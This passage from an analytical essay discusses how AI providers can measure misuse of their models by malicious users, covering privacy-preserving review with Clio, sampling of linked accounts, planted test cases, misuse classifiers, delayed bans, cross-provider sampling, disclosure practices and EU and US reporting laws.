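Privacy is a stronger objection. The procedure would have a stranger read the conversations of the 20,000 people in the low-score sample, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A provider could limit the intrusion by removing names and other identifying details, then having an AI model read the conversations first. A person would read only the accounts the model flags and a small random sample as a check.

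*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for studying conversations without having people read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information. The system groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Analysts see the descriptions and can sort the clusters by size or safety classifier score.

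In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, processing 100 conversations from each of 30,000 accounts would cost less than $1,500, although judging whether an account is malicious may take more work than summarising its topics.

Clio can find misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, and banned them. It has also helped the company find topics where its classifiers flag too much or too little, which could improve the scores used for sampling.

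The same design makes Clio unsuitable for measuring rare misuse. If a few people ask for help with a biological weapon, their conversations either disappear into a larger cluster about biology or form a cluster too small to keep under the rule that protects small groups of innocent users. The published results also leave out business customers and everyone who uses the API, so they don't cover several of the routes that attackers take.

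Researchers also disagree about how well such summaries protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from them, and its results cast doubt on whether Clio's layers of protection are enough. A provider that used Clio-style summaries for random reviews should therefore restrict access to them as it would to the conversations themselves. It could publish only the weighted totals, the number of reviews in each stratum and the reviewers' error rates, none of which requires releasing information about individual users.

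## Sampling what a provider's accounts do not show

Even with perfect reviewers, a random sample of accounts shows only what each account reveals on its own to one provider. In its report on distillation, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

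Some misuse never reaches a reviewer, because the provider doesn't store the conversation or the attacker uses a different model. The networks that resell Claude also spread their traffic across third-party cloud platforms, where Anthropic may know less about the customer.

### Sampling groups of linked accounts

A provider can catch misuse that is spread over many accounts by reviewing linked accounts together. It draws a random sample of accounts, looks for all other accounts linked to each one, and has reviewers judge each group as a single case. Anthropic, for example, linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing.

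Large groups are more likely to enter such a sample because any one of their accounts can bring them in. If the provider samples a fraction f of accounts, a group of m accounts has this chance of selection:

chance of selection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If f is 0.1%, the chance of appearing in the sample is 0.1% for someone with one account, about 2% for a group with 20 accounts and almost 100% for a network with 20,000. Weighting each actor by the inverse of its chance (1,000, about 50 and about 1) gives an estimate of the number of malicious actors. Without the weights, big networks would look far more common than they are.

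Reviewing whole groups is less efficient for questions about accounts, because accounts in the same group tend to be alike. The effective sample size is roughly

accounts reviewed ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the accounts in a group are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. If 1,000 accounts come from 100 groups of ten and ρ is 0.8, they provide about as much information as 122 unrelated accounts.

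The main drawback is privacy, since finding links means comparing payment and connection data for many innocent users. The provider can also miss links or draw false ones. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. If the provider misses such links, reviewers must again judge fragments that look harmless. A false link can make strangers look like accomplices because they use the same VPN or reseller, so reviewers need to be able to split a group.

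### Planting test cases

A provider or an outside auditor can measure recall by planting cases whose correct answer is already known. Testers open ordinary accounts, act out misuse from a script without producing anything dangerous, and record what happens. Detection staff must not know which accounts are tests, and the provider has to remove those accounts from its published totals.

Suppose testers plant 100 accounts. Classifiers flag 80, staff review 50 of those, and the provider bans 45. Recall is then 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 55%. Reviewing more of the flagged accounts would help most in this example. If staff reviewed all 80 and the provider banned the same share of reviewed accounts, bans would rise to 72. If the classifiers instead flagged all 100 accounts but the review and ban rates stayed the same, bans would rise only to about 56.

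Test cases are especially useful for comparing detectors. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. With false alarms limited to 5% of harmless records, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful test segments, compared with 72.7% for another model, Kimi K3, that monitored the text.

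This classifier might not catch 93.1% of real attackers, because its training examples came from vendors and from automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks to test a model, and real attackers may behave differently. A 5% false-alarm rate would also flag 50,000 of every million harmless records, so a provider using the classifier would still need a way to decide which accounts to ban.

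To combine results for different types of misuse, testers need to know how common each type is. If recall is 90% for malware and 30% for scams, overall recall is 78% when malware makes up four fifths of misuse and scams the rest, but 42% when the shares are reversed. The larger problem is that testers can script only the misuse they have thought of. They can reduce this problem by basing some scripts on cases that outsiders or random reviews uncovered.

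### Rescanning old conversations

Sometimes a provider learns to recognise a kind of misuse long after it began. A search of older conversations could help show, for example, whether OpenAI's first Category 5 influence operation really was the first of its kind.

The provider keeps a random sample of conversations, runs a newer detector on them later, and has people confirm the results. Suppose it keeps the conversations of 1% of last year's accounts, and reviewers confirm that 50 of them were malicious, of which the provider had banned only 35 at the time. The other 15 represent about 1,500 missed accounts. The old system's recall appears to be 70%, but this is probably too high, because the new detector may also miss accounts that the old one missed.

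Storage is fairly cheap, but keeping private conversations for longer creates risks for every customer in the sample. Newer detectors can add to the expense, because a classifier like the one Alfano and colleagues tested uses the model's internal activity. Text logs don't contain that activity, so the provider would have to run the old conversations through the model again.

Rescanning can't recover conversations that the provider never stored. It can also repeat the original bias if flagged conversations are kept longer than others, because the archive will then consist largely of misuse that the provider already knew how to find.

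### Delaying some bans

Because bans cut records short, a provider could learn more about the later stages of misuse by delaying some bans. It could randomly choose which newly detected accounts to ban immediately and which to ban after two weeks, then count how many in the second group moved on to activities such as lateral movement.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic would not have seen this shift if it had already closed all the accounts.

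But a provider that delays a ban to study an offender knowingly lets its model keep helping that offender, and the victims have not agreed to take part in the study. While the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report were using a stolen key, they broke into a French retail chain and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. Conversations in OpenAI's Cambodian case mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars. If some of the scammers were trafficked workers, the provider would also be studying people held by force when it could be alerting the authorities.

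Deliberate delay is therefore very hard to justify for fraud, hacking or anything else that could harm people. A short delay is easier to defend for distillation, where the main victim is the provider. For other misuse, a provider can study delays that happened anyway. If a backlog left some accounts open for ten days and others for one, comparing accounts with similar risk scores would give some of the same information. The comparison would be unreliable if staff dealt with the most dangerous accounts first, based on information the scores leave out.

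### Drawing a common sample across providers

When an actor uses several companies' models, each company has a record of only part of the activity. The companies could agree on definitions and dates, draw random samples of accounts in the same way, and have a neutral organisation review them by the same rules. To find actors who appear at more than one company, they could convert email addresses and payment details into codes that can be compared without revealing the originals.

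Matching the samples against each other would find almost nobody. If two companies each sample 1% of their accounts, an actor with one account at each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples. It is much better to check the malicious actors in one company's sample against all of the other company's accounts.

Suppose company A's sample contains 200 malicious actors, and 50 of them also have accounts at company B. If B had already banned 30 of those 50, its recall for actors who use both companies is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 74%. This estimate doesn't rely on B's own detection to find the cases, but it might not apply to actors who use only B.

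Companies already cooperate on individual cases, but a common sample would be harder to arrange because it needs legal agreements, money for the neutral reviewers and companies willing to reveal unflattering results. The sample would miss matches when actors use different details at each company, and it would give the companies no information about people who run open-weight models.

### Starting from confirmed incidents

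Another approach is to start with confirmed incidents of harm. Researchers choose incidents at random from a list supplied by a source such as breach investigators or the police, and look for evidence of which AI models the offenders used. They then ask each provider to search all its accounts, banned or not.

The next example uses invented numbers and assumes that each incident involves a different account.

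| Result | Incidents | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen confirmed incidents | 200 | |
| Offender used AI | 60 | 30% |
| Offender used this provider's model | 25 | 42% |
| Provider had already banned the account | 10 | 40% |

The provider's recall and its uncertainty are

recall = 10 ÷ 25 = 40%

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 25) = 0.098

95% confidence interval = 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.098, or about 21% to 59%

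The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is similar at 23% to 59%. Only 25 of the 200 incidents researchers investigated contribute an account to the estimate of recall. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either way would take about 92 such accounts, so researchers would have to investigate about 740 incidents.

"Already banned" also needs a fixed definition, such as banned before anyone told the provider about the incident. Otherwise a provider could improve its result by closing accounts as soon as researchers asked about them.

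The 40% applies only to actors whose misuse led to a confirmed incident. It excludes those the provider stopped before they caused any harm, which can make recall look too low. Suppose a provider has 100 malicious accounts and bans 50 before they hurt anyone. The other 50 cause incidents, and the provider bans 20 of them before hearing about those incidents. Its recall across all accounts is 70%, but the estimate from a sample of incidents would be 40%.

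The list also leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed, frauds that victims never reported, and failed attacks. Misuse without an identifiable victim, such as research towards a biological weapon, may never appear on it. Some of these omissions could make recall look too high, because intruders who hide from their victims may also be good at hiding from the provider.

Tracing the tools is also difficult, though it can work when both sides leave evidence. For example, in July 2026 Microsoft described a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 used the same method. But an offender who only asked a model to translate a message may leave no sign of it. If another ten of the 200 incidents involved the provider's model but nobody discovered this, and the provider had banned none of those accounts, its recall would be 10 out of 35, or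 29%. Banned accounts may also be easier to trace because the provider has already studied them.

Confirmed incidents can be useful even when nobody chose them at random. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, show how confirmed misses put an upper limit on recall:

recall ≤ correct removals ÷ (correct removals + confirmed misses)

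If a provider banned 1,000 accounts for hacking and outsiders confirmed 250 others that it had missed, its recall could not be higher than 80%. It could be much lower, because the 250 include only the misses that someone reported. The limit holds regardless of who reports the misses, as long as the 1,000 include every account the provider correctly banned for hacking in the same period and the 250 are all genuine misses.

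### What a report should disclose

Most providers will not run all these studies, but they can publish enough details about their existing data for readers to judge it. The table compares a basic list of such details with what Guru and colleagues published about their 832 accounts.

| What to disclose | What it allows readers to do | In the 832-account study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, products and dates | Put the right group in the denominator | Given |
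| Detection channels, with a count for each | See which kinds of misuse the data favours | Two channels named, without counts |
| Inclusion rule | Judge how included cases differ from the rest | Enough detail to match activity to ATT&CK |
| Counts flagged, reviewed, banned, coded and published | Calculate losses at each stage and set bounds | Only the final 832 |
| Dated changes to rules, detectors and scoring | Separate changes in misuse from changes in measurement | Better detection mentioned, without dates |
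| Estimates of false positives, recall and coding errors | Correct the figures or judge their uncertainty | Not given |

Most of the missing items would take little work to add, because providers should already have counts for each stage and channel. Recall requires new measurement, but a provider that hasn't measured it can say so, which is more useful than leaving readers to assume it is high.

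If Anthropic repeats the study, the dates of changes to its safeguards will matter a great deal. It now blocks some prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, in real time on its most capable models. It also sends riskier work that could serve attack or defence through a programme for verified defenders. Both changes could alter which accounts get banned and how much their records contain, even if attackers behave as before.

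Agarwal and colleagues would also require a provider to report how many of a given period's bans it later reversed, rather than how many bans it reversed during that period. Some of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026 may date from 2025, so dividing them by the 11.4 million bans of 2026 could mix bans from different years.

A provider should also commit to an error target in advance. In the paper's illustration, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million, or 4.7%. It has missed its target even though nobody knows how many wronged users never appealed. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes (1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000). A low number of reversals, however, wouldn't prove the platform had met its target.

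*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on what they disclose, including whether they publish statistics on enforcing their usage policies. A ban total is such a statistic, so a developer could meet this criterion without publishing most of the items in the table.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring this kind of disclosure. Under its reporting rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), companies must report the accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall of each automated moderation system. They must explain how they calculated these figures and describe any change that affects how they count. They must also report complaints and reversals, and measure users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views.

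These rules will produce some misuse statistics, but they were written for services that show content to an audience. A share of views means little when someone privately asks a model to write malware. Anthropic's first report under the new template covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company says the format is "not always suitable" for such a service. Claude Code, which 80% of the actors in the 832-account study misused, is a separate product.

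The rules also leave companies free to choose how they calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. By that definition, Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 would be 99.6% accurate, and rejecting more appeals would improve the figure. The Act doesn't require companies to set a target in advance either.

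Larger services have additional duties. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function is now subject to independent audits and data-access requirements as well as transparency reporting (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Search has 159.1 million EU users, but they are only part of ChatGPT's audience, and someone who asks for help with a scam may never use it. Anthropic calculated that Claude was well below the 45-million-user threshold for these duties in the six months to October 2025.

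US state laws focus on severe risks instead of everyday misuse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The two laws could produce a count of serious incidents but not a rate of misuse, and the threshold for a serious incident is very high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An operation like the Cambodian scam network would normally fall far below that. A year with no reported incidents could therefore still include a large amount of fraud and hacking.

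Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's systems could plant test cases, recheck a random sample of accounts that no classifier had flagged, and verify the counts at each stage. The public would get a misuse statistic only if the audit included such work, rather than just checking whether the developer followed its own procedures, and the developer published the results.
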